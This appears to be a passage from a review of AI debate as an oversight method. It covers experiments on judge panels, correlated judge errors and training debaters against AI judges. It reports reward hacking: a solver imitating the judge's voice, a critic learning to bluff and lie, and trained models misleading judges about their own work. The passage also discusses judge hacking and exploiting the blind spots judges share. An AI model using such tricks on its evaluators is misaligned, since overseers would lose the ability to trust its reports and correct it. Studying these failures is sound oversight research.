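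Chen and colleagues tested how well these methods find errors in GPT-4's responses to three kinds of tasks. They measured performance with an F2 score, which gives more weight to catching errors than to avoiding false alarms. In the competitive and collaborative versions, the first model in each pair was also the judge. The table gives averages over ten runs.

| Debaters | Better model alone | Competition | Consensus | Collaboration |
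|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 70B | 81.0 | 62.1 | 82.1 | 83.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o mini | 81.0 | 71.0 | 82.4 | 83.1 |
| GPT-4o mini, Mistral Small | 81.0 | 42.9 | 76.9 | 79.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, Mistral Small | 77.3 | 60.8 | 77.2 | 79.8 |

Collaboration did far better than competition, but it beat the better of the two models working alone by less than three points and lost to it in one pairing. The choice of score also makes these results hard to interpret. About 62% of the responses contained an error, so a judge that flagged every response would have scored about 89, more than any method in the table. Competition may have scored badly partly because it made the judge less likely to report errors.

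A test that used ordinary accuracy supports part of the result. On school mathematics problems, with a budget of eight model calls, two smaller models got 90.2% right when they collaborated and 47.4% when they competed. The better model alone got 91.4%, so competition greatly reduced accuracy and collaboration didn't improve it.

Chen and colleagues also argue mathematically that collaboration is at least as good as either competitive debate or consensus. Competitive debate always has a "babbling" equilibrium, in which the debaters' messages contain no information about the answer. Consensus can discard a disagreement that would have corrected the judge.

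However, this argument compares the worst equilibrium of competition with the best equilibrium of the other two methods. It also assumes that collaborating debaters want to give the judge information about the right answer, but if developers could reward debaters directly for doing that, they would have little need for debate.

### Debaters who work towards agreement

Disagreement Resolution, a method published in July 2026, goes further by letting debaters change sides. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* takes its approach from human mediation, in which a mediator helps people settle a dispute themselves. It also involves two models and a judge:

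1. The models answer a question separately. If their answers differ, each gives its reasons.
2. Each model reads the other's argument and identifies the crux, the premise, step or smaller question on which their disagreement depends.
3. Each model updates its confidence, keeps its answer or adopts the other's, and writes a new argument.
4. They stop when they agree, or after five turns.
5. The judge reads the exchange and gives the final answer.

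In the painting example, Alice and Bob might find that their crux is whether the blue paint is original or a later repair. If a laboratory report shows that the paint lies beneath the original varnish, Bob can adopt Alice's date. The judge would then only have to check whether the paint is original.

The researchers tested the method on 620 difficult multiple-choice questions. They kept only questions on which the two models disagreed and one of them was right. The judges, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B, were much weaker than the models they judged. The table shows the percentage of right answers, averaged over both judges and three sets of questions.

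| Method | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | Both pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.2 | 19.9 | 19.6 |
| Debate | 52.2 | 46.3 | 49.2 |
| Separate advice from both models | 59.3 | 54.6 | 57.0 |
| Disagreement Resolution | 56.5 | 67.6 | 62.1 |
| Always trusting the better model | 64.4 | 64.9 | 64.6 |

Disagreement Resolution beat debate by about 13 points. But debate was a weak baseline, since choosing randomly between the two models' answers would have been right half the time. Always trusting the better model would have beaten both methods overall, although a supervisor might not know in advance which model was better. GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking were the only pair that did better together than the better model did alone.

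Two models can agree on a wrong answer, which the researchers call an "agreement trap". The judge, GPT-4o-mini, was supposed to catch such errors but almost never did. The models agreed on at least 96% of the questions, and the judge accepted 605 of the 607 answers they agreed on.

With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, this judge's final answer was wrong on about 40% of the questions, nearly always because the models had agreed on a wrong answer. On questions from Humanity's Last Exam, the hardest of the three sets, it was wrong on 54 of 88. One of the models had started with the right answer every time, so when they agreed on a wrong one, that model had changed its answer during the debate.

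Agreement may depend on which model gives in more easily. GPT-4o adopted the other model's answer in 86% of its recorded moves, compared with 46% for Claude Sonnet 4. More than a third of GPT-4o's moves went from a right answer to a wrong one. A supervisor who sees only the final agreement can't tell whether one model found a flaw or gave in.

A defender of the method can reply that a very weak judge contributes little anyway. A judge that can only guess between two arguments will do better by accepting the answer the models agree on, provided they agree on the right answer more than half the time. The researchers prove a version of this for models whose confidence is a good guide to whether they are right.

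That defense depends on the models trying to find the truth. The researchers assume that they generally do, and say that a dishonest model would make debate and Disagreement Resolution similarly vulnerable. But a debater in a zero-sum game gains by exposing a dishonest opponent, while Disagreement Resolution doesn't reward a model for holding out against a false agreement. The experiment also left out questions on which both models began with the same wrong answer. On those questions, the models would have no disagreement to resolve, and the judge would have no warning of the error.

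## Panels of judges and judges' prior beliefs

Adding judges is another way to guard against mistakes, because one judge may notice what another missed. But if the judges share a false belief, a debater who argues from it may convince all of them.

### Arguments for what a judge already believes

In 2018, Irving and colleagues asked what would happen if Alice opened a debate with a false statement that the judge already believed. Her opponent, Bob, might have a sound refutation and still lose. A debate follows a single line of argument, which may depend on a premise that both debaters accept but the judge doesn't. Since the debaters agree on it, they may not think to defend it.

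Psychologists call this weakness belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable instead of whether it follows from the premises. For example, someone might argue that all flowers need water and roses need water, so roses are flowers. The conclusion is true, which makes the argument easy to accept, but the reasoning is invalid because things other than flowers also need water.

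The 2018 paper lists five possible remedies:

1. Take a majority vote among several randomly chosen judges.
2. Give more weight to better judges. Researchers could identify them by comparing their verdicts with the majority's, or by separate tests. Earlier studies had found less belief bias in people who scored higher on cognitive ability and open-mindedness.
3. Change the instructions or the setting. People can score higher on science tests when the instructions direct them to what is known instead of what they believe.
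4. Find out which questions people judge badly, and don't rely on debate for those.
5. Train the judges, or let them practice.

Irving and his co-authors expected skilled debaters to learn to influence belief bias too. That would help if the bias is easier to reduce than to increase, and would do harm otherwise. Eight years later, in *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues still listed biased judgment among five bottlenecks in human supervision of AI, and wrote that researchers had barely examined the psychology of these judgments.

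### Claims about COVID-19

Most debate experiments use questions on which judges have no opinion. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, chose COVID-19, a subject on which people disagree strongly. They selected 68 judges from 650 candidates, 34 with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 skeptics. The judges assessed claims from a set of 121 that experts had checked against journal articles. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block viral aerosols less well than surgical masks.

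Each judge first said whether a claim was true. Two copies of GPT-4o then argued opposite sides for three rounds, citing sources, and the judge could question them. In consultancy, only one copy argued. The table shows the percentage of right answers over 448 sessions of each kind.

| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2 | 71.1 | 63.4 | 55.9 |
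| Skeptical | 62.0 | 69.0 | 59.3 | 64.3 |
| All | 63.2 | 70.1 | 61.4 | 60.0 |

Debate improved the accuracy of both mainstream and skeptical judges by seven points. The researchers emphasize that it beat consultancy by 15.2 points among mainstream judges but by only 4.7 among skeptics, where the lead could be due to chance. The lead was larger among mainstream judges because consultancy made them less accurate.

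When a consultant argued against a correct answer, mainstream judges abandoned it in about 60% of sessions and skeptics in 39%. Skeptics were also slightly less likely to adopt a correct answer when a consultant argued for it (72% versus 78%), so they may have been harder to persuade in general.

Debate also gave judges a better idea of how far to trust their own answers. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a judge's stated confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better. Judges scored 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. A judge who always reported 50% confidence would have scored 0.25, so judges were overconfident enough after consultancy to do worse than that.

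In a second study, AI models replaced the human judges. AI judges given a persona that copied a person's demographic profile and beliefs about COVID-19 were right 78.5% of the time after a debate, compared with 69.8% for AI judges without personas and 70.1% for people. Rahman and colleagues see this as a sign that such judges could help supervise advanced models. However, a model playing a skeptic may not make the mistakes a real skeptic would, so its accuracy is poor evidence of how real skeptics would judge.

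### Ten technologies and 507 people

In a study accepted by the AI conference NeurIPS in 2026, Carro and colleagues instead chose topics on which most people have only weak beliefs. The ten topics included supersonic aircraft, nuclear fusion, quantum computers, mirror-image molecules and images of black holes. Each topic had a true and a false general statement, and ten narrower questions, each with a true and a false answer.

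For example, the false general statement about supersonic aircraft was that nobody had built a reliable one. One of the narrower questions was about American policy in the 1970s. The true answer was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights, and the false one was that it funded research and then gave up. Each debater had to keep to the general statement that matched its answer. The honest debater cited Concorde, the supersonic airliner that entered service in 1976, and the dishonest one replied, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist."

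The researchers called judges who began with the true general belief "grounded" and the others "erroneous". Across five experiments they collected verdicts from 507 people, each of whom saw only one debate or consultancy. This is how the judges in the two basic experiments changed their answers:

| | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | 92 | 80 |
| Right beforehand | 38 (41.3%) | 41 (51.3%) |
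| Changed from wrong to right | 19 | 16 |
| Changed from right to wrong | 4 | 18 |
| Right afterward | 53 (57.6%) | 39 (48.8%) |

Debate corrected about a third of the judges who began with the wrong answer and misled about a tenth of those who began with the right one. Consultancy did slightly more harm than good, yet it raised the judges' average confidence more than debate did, from 57 to 73 out of 100 compared with 58 to 68.

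The improvement after debate is unlikely to be luck (p = 0.028 after correction for the number of tests), but the final accuracy is low. The judges got 53 of 92 questions right, and someone tossing a coin would do at least that well about 9% of the time. Prior beliefs still mattered after debate. Erroneous judges improved from 20% to 44%, so most still chose the wrong answer, while grounded judges improved from 62% to 70%.

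In another experiment, 89 people read a debate on one question and then answered a different question on the same topic. For example, someone who had read about the 1970s ban might have to say whether a crash in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight. The participants answered correctly 58.4% of the time. The researchers take this as a sign that the corrections carried over to related questions, but the result was not clearly better than chance.

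Judges' confidence helped with the fourth remedy on the 2018 list, knowing which verdicts not to rely on. Across the debate and group discussion experiments, accuracy after the debate was 61% for all judges and 75% for those who were at least 85% confident. A supervisor who kept only the confident verdicts would have discarded almost three-quarters of the total.

### AI judges with induced beliefs

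AI judges started with much more knowledge of these topics. The table shows the accuracy of six models given no instructions about what to believe.

| Judge | Right before debate (%) | Right after debate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9 | 96.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8 | 91.3 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4 | 84.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3 | 79.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9 | 90.4 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3 | 47.5 |

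Only GPT-5.2's gain and Gemma's loss are too large to attribute to chance. Gemma, a small Google model, answered most questions correctly at first but ended up slightly less accurate than a coin toss. The two other small models, from Alibaba and Meta, also got worse, though less clearly. Consultancy reduced Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy too, from 84.4% to 76.6%.

Carro and colleagues had to induce false beliefs in models to compare them with people who hold such beliefs. They did this mainly through the system prompt, the standing instructions a model reads before a conversation. Half of the judges received the true general statement as their belief, and half received the false one. With the small models, they also tried adding a demographic persona and directly adjusting the model's internal activity.

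Under these instructions, Claude Sonnet 4's overall accuracy barely changed, falling from 52.3% to 50.8%. Its grounded copies became more accurate, but the accuracy of its erroneous copies fell from 13% to 8%, so debate moved each group further toward its assigned belief. Gemini 2.5 Pro behaved more like the human judges. The accuracy of its erroneous copies rose from 4% to 20%, which raised its overall accuracy from 50% to 60%.

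It is unclear whether the models that kept their false beliefs did so because of bias or because they were following the prompt. Their instructions were to answer from the assigned perspective but to change their minds if the debate gave them strong enough reasons. A person who believes that supersonic aircraft never existed has no such conflicting instructions. The comparison with people is also uneven because the models had probably learned most of the facts in training. Newer models have since surpassed all of these judges.

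### What a vote can correct

A majority vote can remove errors that judges make independently. Suppose each judge is wrong in 20% of debates, independently of the others. A panel of three reaches the wrong verdict only when at least two judges are wrong about the same debate, which has a probability of 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³, or 10.4%.

Now suppose that most of the errors come from a shared belief. Each judge is still wrong in 20 of the 100 debates, but in 15 of those, every judge makes the same mistake. Each judge's other five errors fall independently among the remaining 85 debates.

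| Judges voting | Wrong verdicts per 100, independent errors | Wrong verdicts per 100, mostly shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 15.8 |
| 5 | 5.8 | 15.2 |
| 9 | 2.0 | 15.0 |

The panel gets those 15 debates wrong however many judges vote. Voting also lowers accuracy on questions that most judges get wrong. If each judge has a 40% chance of being right and they decide independently, a panel of three is right 35% of the time and a panel of nine 27%.

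Shared errors are more dangerous in a debate than this arithmetic implies, because a debater can look for them. Researchers use the term "judge hacking" for winning by exploiting a judge's weaknesses rather than by being right. According to Carro and colleagues, Voudouris, Witte and Akata argued in a 2026 paper on judge hacking that judges' systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and that diverse juries might reduce the risk.

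The prime-counting debate, in which the judge tests only the last number in dispute, shows why. Suppose Alice says that there are 32 primes up to 128, one too many, and counts 91 as the extra one. Bob correctly traces the error to 91. But 91 looks prime, and a judge who fails to notice that it equals 7 × 13 will rule for Alice. Even if the judge is right about all the other numbers, Alice can win by exploiting this one predictable mistake, because she decides where to put the false claim.

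Three judges who all think 91 is prime would reach the same wrong verdict. Suppose instead that one judge is wrong only about 91, another only about 87 (3 × 29) and the third only about 119 (7 × 17). None of them is better than the original judge, but for every number, at least two of the three are right, so Alice can't get a majority to accept a composite number as the extra prime.

### Voting, discussion and giving way

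Carro and colleagues tested how well people judge in groups of three by combining the votes of judges who had read the same debate. The members of these 72 groups never met. The majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% afterward. Giving confident judges more weight raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%, the best result of any method, but the gain over a simple majority was two groups.

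Most of this improvement came from the debates. In the three experiments that supplied the groups, single judges were right about 59% of the time after a debate, so voting added only about four percentage points. Voting would add roughly that much if the judges' errors were independent, but 72 groups are too few to establish that they were.

In one experiment, discussing a debate in small groups did not measurably improve people's accuracy. Participants read the debate and then talked it over for three to ten minutes, with a researcher keeping the conversation going. Their accuracy rose from 52.0% before the debate to 63.0% after it, and was 62.2% after the discussion.

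The AI panels had three or seven members with induced beliefs. Each debate went to one panel where grounded judges outnumbered erroneous ones by one, and to another where erroneous judges outnumbered grounded ones by one. If every judge had voted for its assigned belief, the panels would have been right half the time. The table gives final accuracy as a percentage. "Copies" means every judge was Claude Sonnet 4.

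| Panel | Three judges | Seven judges |
|---|---|---|
| Copies, majority vote | 53.8 | 56.3 |
| Copies, vote weighted by confidence | 55.3 | 62.1 |
| Copies, discussion | 50.0 | 48.1 |
| Copies, discussion until they agree | 44.0 | Not tested |
| Different models, discussion | 63.1 | 64.3 |

No difference between three and seven judges was statistically significant. The seven-judge weighted vote looks better, but it was already right 63.1% of the time before the debate.

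The copies in a discussion tended to adopt the majority's view. In panels of three, a judge who disagreed with the other two after the debate changed its answer in 25% of cases, compared with 8% for judges in the majority. When the panel had to agree, 54% of dissenters gave way.

Suppose two of three judges are told to believe that supersonic aircraft never existed, and the third believes they did. After the debate, the third judge reads the other two judges' arguments for the wrong answer. These look like independent confirmation, although both come from copies of the same model with the same false instruction. The third judge can't tell this from the discussion and may conclude that it made the mistake.

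Dissenters with the right belief were more confident on average than dissenters with the wrong one, but they changed their answers more often. In panels of three copies, 26% of dissenters with the right belief abandoned it, and 18% of those with the wrong belief adopted the right answer. In panels of seven, the figures were 17% and 9%. Carro and colleagues suggest that this could challenge the idea that lying is harder than refuting a lie. They also offer a less worrying explanation, that the models followed the instruction to hold a false belief more firmly.

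Forcing agreement did the most harm where the majority was right. Panels with a grounded majority fell from 93% to 82% accuracy during the discussion. Some correct majorities must have given in to a dissenter. Conformity can't explain the drop, because the mistaken judges in those panels were usually in the minority.

Panels of different models did better. In panels of seven, only 11% of grounded dissenters abandoned the right answer, while 28% of erroneous dissenters adopted it, and the discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64%. These panels started about ten points ahead of the copies, so the final scores in the table exaggerate the benefit of diversity. Their members also had different demographic personas, so the experiment can't separate the effect of personas from the effect of models. It also didn't include a simple vote among different models, which should work best according to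 the arithmetic.

### How independent AI judges are

Several studies have measured whether different models make different mistakes when grading answers, a task close to judging debates. For panels of copies of a single model, *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports error correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax on one benchmark. A correlation of 0 would mean independent errors, and 1 identical ones.

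By a standard formula, a panel of n judges with such a correlation, ρ, is equivalent to about n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent votes. Nine judges are equivalent to 1.05 votes at a correlation of 0.95, and to 1.4 at 0.7. Mixing models from different families helped less than it would have if their votes were independent. The title of *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) describes a similar result for panels of commercial models. By the formula, nine judges are equivalent to two votes when the correlation is about 0.44.

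*SLMJury* (2026) tested five small models as judges, both alone and in all ten possible juries of three. The best jury was right only slightly more often than the best single judge (89.61% vs. 89.55%), because the strongest judges made most of the same mistakes. The models did worse when they debated their verdicts, and no debating group did better than its strongest member working alone.

Stronger judges may not solve the problem. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 83 confident errors by a judging model called Jev. The researchers gave the same cases to advanced models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, and the median of their three scores matched Jev's wrong answer in 82 cases. Some of the human labels may be wrong, which would also make good judges appear to share an error. Even so, an organizer who chose judges from three companies would have seen near-perfect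 agreement and could not have used it to tell whether the judges were right.

AI juries disagree more often about debates on policy. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) had six AI judges, two copies each of three models, rule on 60 debates between AI models. One motion was whether to limit individual shareholdings in large social media platforms. The judges were unanimous in only 23 debates (38.3%).

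| Judges who disagreed with the rest | Debates |
|---|---|
| None | 23 |
| One | 11 |
| Two | 19 |
| Three (an even split) | 7 |

Unanimity among six judges is hard to reach. On average, 81% of the judges voted with the majority, counting either half of an even split as a majority. Two dissenters were more common than one, as would happen if both copies of a model often voted together. In that case, the jury was closer to three independent judges than six.

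Prasad and Nguyen tried to write balanced motions, but the opposition won 71.7% of the debates. The motions may have favored the opposition, or the judges may have shared a bias that a vote couldn't remove. Prasad and Nguyen couldn't tell which, because they had no right answers or human verdicts to compare with the jury's decisions. They did not use those decisions for their main findings.

### AI panels for debates between people

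The organizer of an AI-judged human debate usually faces the same difficulty, since many motions have no known answer. Agreement among the judges is easy to measure, but it is weak evidence that they are right, because they may share a bias. If a model favors the last speaker, for example, nine copies of it will tend to do the same. An organizer could check for shared biases before the competition by giving the panel old debates with the order or labels changed and seeing whether the votes move in the same direction.

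In a policy debate of the kind Robin Hanson proposes, the error that AI judges are most likely to share is the conventional view of the policy. Models from different companies learn from much the same text, so they may all start with that view. A debater with evidence against it would then have to overcome the same belief in every judge. Telling some judges to start from the opposite view would make the panel look more balanced, but in Carro's experiment assigned beliefs often decided the verdict. With equal numbers of judges on each side, the organizer would in effect choose the result through the casting vote.

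The results support collecting each judge's vote before any of them reads another's reasons. The organizer could still publish the reasons and the vote split afterward, so the debaters could see whether the decision was close. Weighting votes by confidence is riskier with models than it was with people. In 61.7% of the debates in Prasad and Nguyen's experiment, both debating models ended up at least 75% sure they would win. Models may be better calibrated as judges than as debaters, but an organizer would need to check.

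A human added to a panel of AI models might make errors more independent of theirs than another model would. When Carro and colleagues had people discuss debates with two AI models, the people improved only from 54% to 57%, a difference that could be due to chance. But the researchers had told each model which answer to defend, so the discussion was more like another round of debate than a panel of human and AI judges.

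On motions about values, judges may disagree because they apply different standards, in which case there is no error for a vote to average out. If three models prioritize individual liberty and two prioritize equality, the verdict will tend to depend on which models the organizer chose. A human panel has the same problem, but its members can explain their standards to the debaters and be held accountable for them.

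## Using the AI judge's verdict to train the debaters

When an AI model judges a debate between people, its verdict informs a decision, such as which team advances or whether a city should charge for parking, and a mistake leads to one bad decision. In oversight debate, software uses the verdict as a reward to train the debaters, making them more likely to repeat whatever won. If the judge keeps making the same mistake, the debaters learn to exploit that mistake.

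### The training loop

Training repeats a loop like this one many times:

1. One copy of the model, Alice, answers a question.
2. Another copy, Bob, argues against her answer.
3. The judge reads the exchange and decides who won, or how likely Alice is to be right.
4. Software converts the decision into a reward for each debater.
5. The software adjusts the model so that it writes more of what earned a high reward and less of what earned a low one.
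6. The adjusted model plays both roles in the next batch of debates.

The judge usually stays the same throughout, and nothing in the loop tells the model which answers are true.

Suppose 1% of Alice's answers are wrong but contain a trick that makes them win 90% of the time, while her ordinary answers win 50% of the time. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume each round of training scales the share of each kind of answer in proportion to how often it wins. The ratio of trick answers to ordinary answers then grows by a factor of 0.9/0.5, or 1.8, every round.

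| Rounds of training | Answers that use the trick |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 5 | 16% |
| 10 | 78% |
| 15 | 99% |

Someone who tested the judge before training would find that the trick caused less than one error per 100 answers, but after 15 rounds of training it would cause about 89. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means earning a high reward without doing the task well.

Bob's role is to stop this. If he exposed the trick often enough to cut its success rate from 90% to 40%, the ratio would shrink by a fifth each round and the trick would die out.

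### First attempts

In 2023, Ansh Radhakrishnan of Anthropic trained versions of the company's Claude 2 model to debate questions about stories that the judge couldn't see. Each debater wrote one argument without reading the other's. The winner's reward depended on how strongly the judge preferred its answer, and the loser's penalty was the same size.

Radhakrishnan also trained the judge, using the correct answers to the practice questions. After 50 training steps, its accuracy on new questions rose from 73.1% to 77.7%. A judge trained on the same questions without seeing any arguments stayed at about 67%. However, judges were not clearly more accurate when the debaters were more skilled. The improvement came from training the judge, which requires correct answers that a supervisor often doesn't have.

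Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, kept the judge fixed while they trained the debaters. The debaters were copies of Llama 3 8B, a small Meta model, and again only they could read the story. The model wrote two versions of a speech, and the software played out the debate from each. Training then made the model more likely to write the version that left the judge more confident in the model's side.

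The model won 31% of its debates against other versions of itself before this training and 67% afterward. The judge's accuracy rose by four percentage points. Training consultants in a similar way made them more persuasive but didn't make the judge more accurate. The debaters learned to quote almost twice as much of the story, while the consultants mostly repeated quotations they had already used.

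Arnesen and colleagues used a version of GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, which they had trained to predict the verdicts of human judges, about 10% of which may have been wrong. It learned from transcripts of Michael's experiment with human experts and Khan's experiment with AI debaters. The set of transcripts that the researchers drew from these experiments to train the debaters contained 97 debates written by people and 335 written by AI models. They tested the judge, however, on debates between AI models.

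The rebuttals seem to have contributed little to the judge's accuracy. The judge was right 75% of the time when it read speeches by two consultants who hadn't seen each other's arguments, compared with 77% for debate and 68% for a single consultant.

### The Google DeepMind experiment

In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues tested debate training on problems where the debaters had no text hidden from the judge. The problems were competition mathematics similar to the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong high school students. The debaters were copies of a model comparable to Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Working alone, the judge solved about 67% of the problems set aside for testing. The debating model began slightly below that score but soon surpassed it.

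Alice and Bob reason in private before they write, and the judge sees only Alice's solution and Bob's short critique. The judge votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is right, and these votes determine both Alice's and Bob's rewards.

The researchers compared debate with two other kinds of training. In the judge-only baseline, the same judge graded Alice's solutions without a critic. In the other comparison, software checked her answers against the correct ones, which showed how much the model could learn from nearly perfect feedback.

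| Source of the reward | Highest accuracy on new problems | Accuracy after the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | Falls |
| Debate | 74.7% | Stays near the peak |
| Correct answers | 77.3% | Levels off |

Debate improved on the judge-only baseline by 2.1 points, about 45% of the 4.7-point improvement from training on correct answers.

Two points is a small gain, and the researchers put more weight on what happened after the peak. In judge-only training, Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy fell. A developer without the correct answers would see only the rising reward and not know when to stop. With debate, the reward rose more slowly and continued training did little harm.

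The researchers also measured how well the judge told right answers from wrong ones, using a correlation where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. The correlation fell steadily in judge-only training but stayed stable for much longer with debate.

During judge-only training, Alice began adding comments to her solutions that were made to look like the words of the judge or Bob. About 90% of her solutions contained such comments by 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. The judge's evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became superficial.

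A trick like this can work on almost any problem, while the mathematics that solves one problem may be useless for the next. Kenton and colleagues suggest this is why gains in reward from the AI judge carried over to new problems better than gains from checking for correct answers did.

The comparison somewhat favors debate. To keep training stable, the researchers made each adjustment to the debating model a quarter of the usual size, and half of every batch trained Bob instead of Alice. Both changes would slow Alice's learning, which would delay hacking even if Bob's critiques were useless.

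A test with a weakened judge is better evidence that the exchange itself helped. The researchers stopped the judge from reasoning in private and limited its evaluations to fewer than 50 words. The judge remained most reliable when Alice could reply to Bob, less reliable with only his critique, and least reliable with no critic. When Alice could reply, her accuracy nearly matched her accuracy under the normal judge with one critique. The reply had made no difference with the normal judge.

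Debate also worked when the researchers instructed Alice to give wrong answers. Early in training, Alice sometimes revealed the instruction with remarks such as "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". Later, Alice ignored it and reached about the same peak accuracy as before, probably because solving the problem was the easier way to win. However, a model that had learned to deceive in earlier training might be harder to change than one that was only instructed to give wrong answers.

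Two simpler ideas failed. Asking the judge to choose the better of two solutions led to faster hacking, and making Alice write short numbered steps lowered her peak accuracy.

### What the critic learned

Bob learned to point out steps that Alice had skipped, but he also learned to quibble over the wording of problems. He used bold type and capital letters to insist that her solution contained a catastrophic flaw. In some runs, his instructions were to confirm correct solutions. He often did so early in training but rarely by the end, because his reward was higher when Alice lost.

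In preliminary runs with no limit on the length of Bob's critiques, the critiques grew much longer, Bob won almost every debate, and Alice's accuracy collapsed. The researchers then limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and penalized Bob for going over. He could still reason in private for as long as he liked. The researchers think debaters will hack the judge unless the rules restrict them.

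The limit may leave Bob without room to explain a subtle mistake. The judge was also hard to persuade of the truth. In a separate test, Bob learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones when the researchers rewarded him for that directly, but he improved only slowly when they rewarded him for leading the judge to the correct verdict.

In a blog post about the study, Kenton and colleagues explain why they tolerate some of Bob's behavior. After training, they keep only Alice's first answer and discard the critique and any reply. They want a model that solves the task well, so they want her answers to hold up against the strongest criticism they can arrange. They compare Bob to a defense attorney, who argues as forcefully as possible whether or not the client is guilty. They even allow Bob to lie, as long as Alice's answers improve.

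This reasoning is incomplete because Alice and Bob are the same model, so training that teaches Bob to bluff also changes the model that will later answer users' questions. The researchers measured whether the model's final answers were correct and left the effect of debate training on deception for future work. Using separate models would reduce this risk but double the memory needed.

### Whether to train the critic

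Wells, Velja, Feng and Pfau ran a similar experiment in 2026, with more mixed results. As Kenton and colleagues describe it, the solver became more accurate while the critic learned to win with spurious objections. The two studies don't directly contradict each other, because the problems in this one were easier and the model could already solve most of them before training. Carro and colleagues conclude from both studies that debate training is promising but that preventing debaters from exploiting the judge remains an open problem.

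Training can improve the answers even while the judge gets worse. Suppose Bob's attacks make the judge reject 70% of right solutions and 90% of wrong ones. The judge is usually mistaken about right solutions, but it still accepts 30% of them and only 10% of wrong ones, so training favors right solutions. If the attacks worked equally well against both, training on the verdicts would not push Alice toward right solutions.

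Training runs are expensive, and their results depend on many technical settings. In 2026 the research group Arcadia Alignment therefore tested debate rules without training a model. For each question, the group generated 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each critique. A judge scored the resulting debates. The group then calculated what would happen if a debater drew several of its options at random and used the one that scored best, a procedure called best-of-N.

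If N options rank from 1 (worst) to N (best) and the debater draws n of them, with repeats allowed, the option with rank r has this chance of selection:

(r/N)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/N)ⁿ

If a debater has 50 equally likely solutions, the judge's favorite has a 2% chance of being drawn when the debater draws once and an 18% chance when it draws ten times. If that solution is wrong but persuasive, selecting the draw the judge likes most makes it more common, much as training would.

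The main tests used 28 questions. On programming problems, selecting the solutions the judge rated highest made the answers less accurate, and adding a critic prevented this. On visual puzzles, selection raised accuracy by 20 points even without a critic. Letting the solver reply to the critic helped on both kinds of problem but hurt on formal mathematical proofs. On those proofs, letting the solver think for longer helped more than debate did.

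Selecting the strongest critiques, however, made no clear difference to accuracy. An ordinary critic worked about as well, which challenges the argument for training an opponent. But in preliminary runs, the Google DeepMind researchers found that critics that didn't train alongside Alice gave no improvement over the judge alone.

Best-of-N can't settle this disagreement. It only selects from what the model already writes, one question at a time, so it can't reproduce a trick that a model learns in training and then uses on every question. A trained critic may be most useful against such tricks. The sample of questions was also too small to detect a modest benefit.

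### Checking one AI judge with another

For tasks without known answers, Kenton and colleagues suggest that the verdicts of a more powerful AI judge, kept out of training, could substitute for the correct answers.

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (March 2026) gives a reason to be careful with this idea. Liu, Yu and colleagues trained models against small AI judges, without debate, and had a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, evaluate the results. When the small judges scored without reasoning first, their scores rose during training while the larger judge's eventually fell. When the small judges reasoned first, both sets of scores rose, which looked like real progress.

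The researchers then read the answers and found that the models had learned to mislead the judges about what the task required and how well the models had done it. The tactic worked on the larger judge even after the researchers rewrote its instructions to warn against it. It also worked on GPT-4.1, which was not used in the training. On a public creative writing test judged by GPT-4.1, a small Llama model scored 89.6%, ahead of Google's Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%.

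There was no opponent to point out the deception, so debate might have prevented some of it. The small judges had also learned from the larger judge's reasoning, which may have given them its weaknesses, but that doesn't explain why GPT-4.1 was fooled.

The result also weakens one of the arguments for debate training. Arnesen and colleagues found that debaters who did well with the judge they trained against also did well with GPT-4o, and took this as a sign that the debaters had learned generally useful ways of arguing. But debaters could also do well with both judges by exploiting a weakness the judges share. The four-point gain in accuracy is firmer evidence, because the researchers measured it against correct answers.

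When a model judges the debate, Kenton and colleagues expect people to design the rules, audit the results and revise the rules. For example, they limited Bob's critiques after early runs showed that he was exploiting the judge.

Auditors can find a common trick by reading relatively few debates. If it appears in 1% of answers, a random sample of 100 has a 63% chance of including it. Once it appears in 16%, a sample of 20 has a 97% chance. Recognizing the trick can be much harder. Anyone can see that Alice is posing as the judge, but a false step in a proof that fools the judge may fool the auditor too. So auditors also need some questions with known answers to check throughout training whether accuracy is rising along with the reward.

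### People who practice for an AI judge

Human debaters also learn from verdicts, though from far fewer debates than a model goes through in training. American policy debaters learned to speak extremely fast because judges penalized unanswered arguments. An AI judge could speed up this learning because it is always available. debate.club gives speakers scores and written feedback after each round. DebateOS's *debate an ai* advertises practice rounds in which an AI judge explains its decision, awards speaker points and suggests an exercise for the next round.

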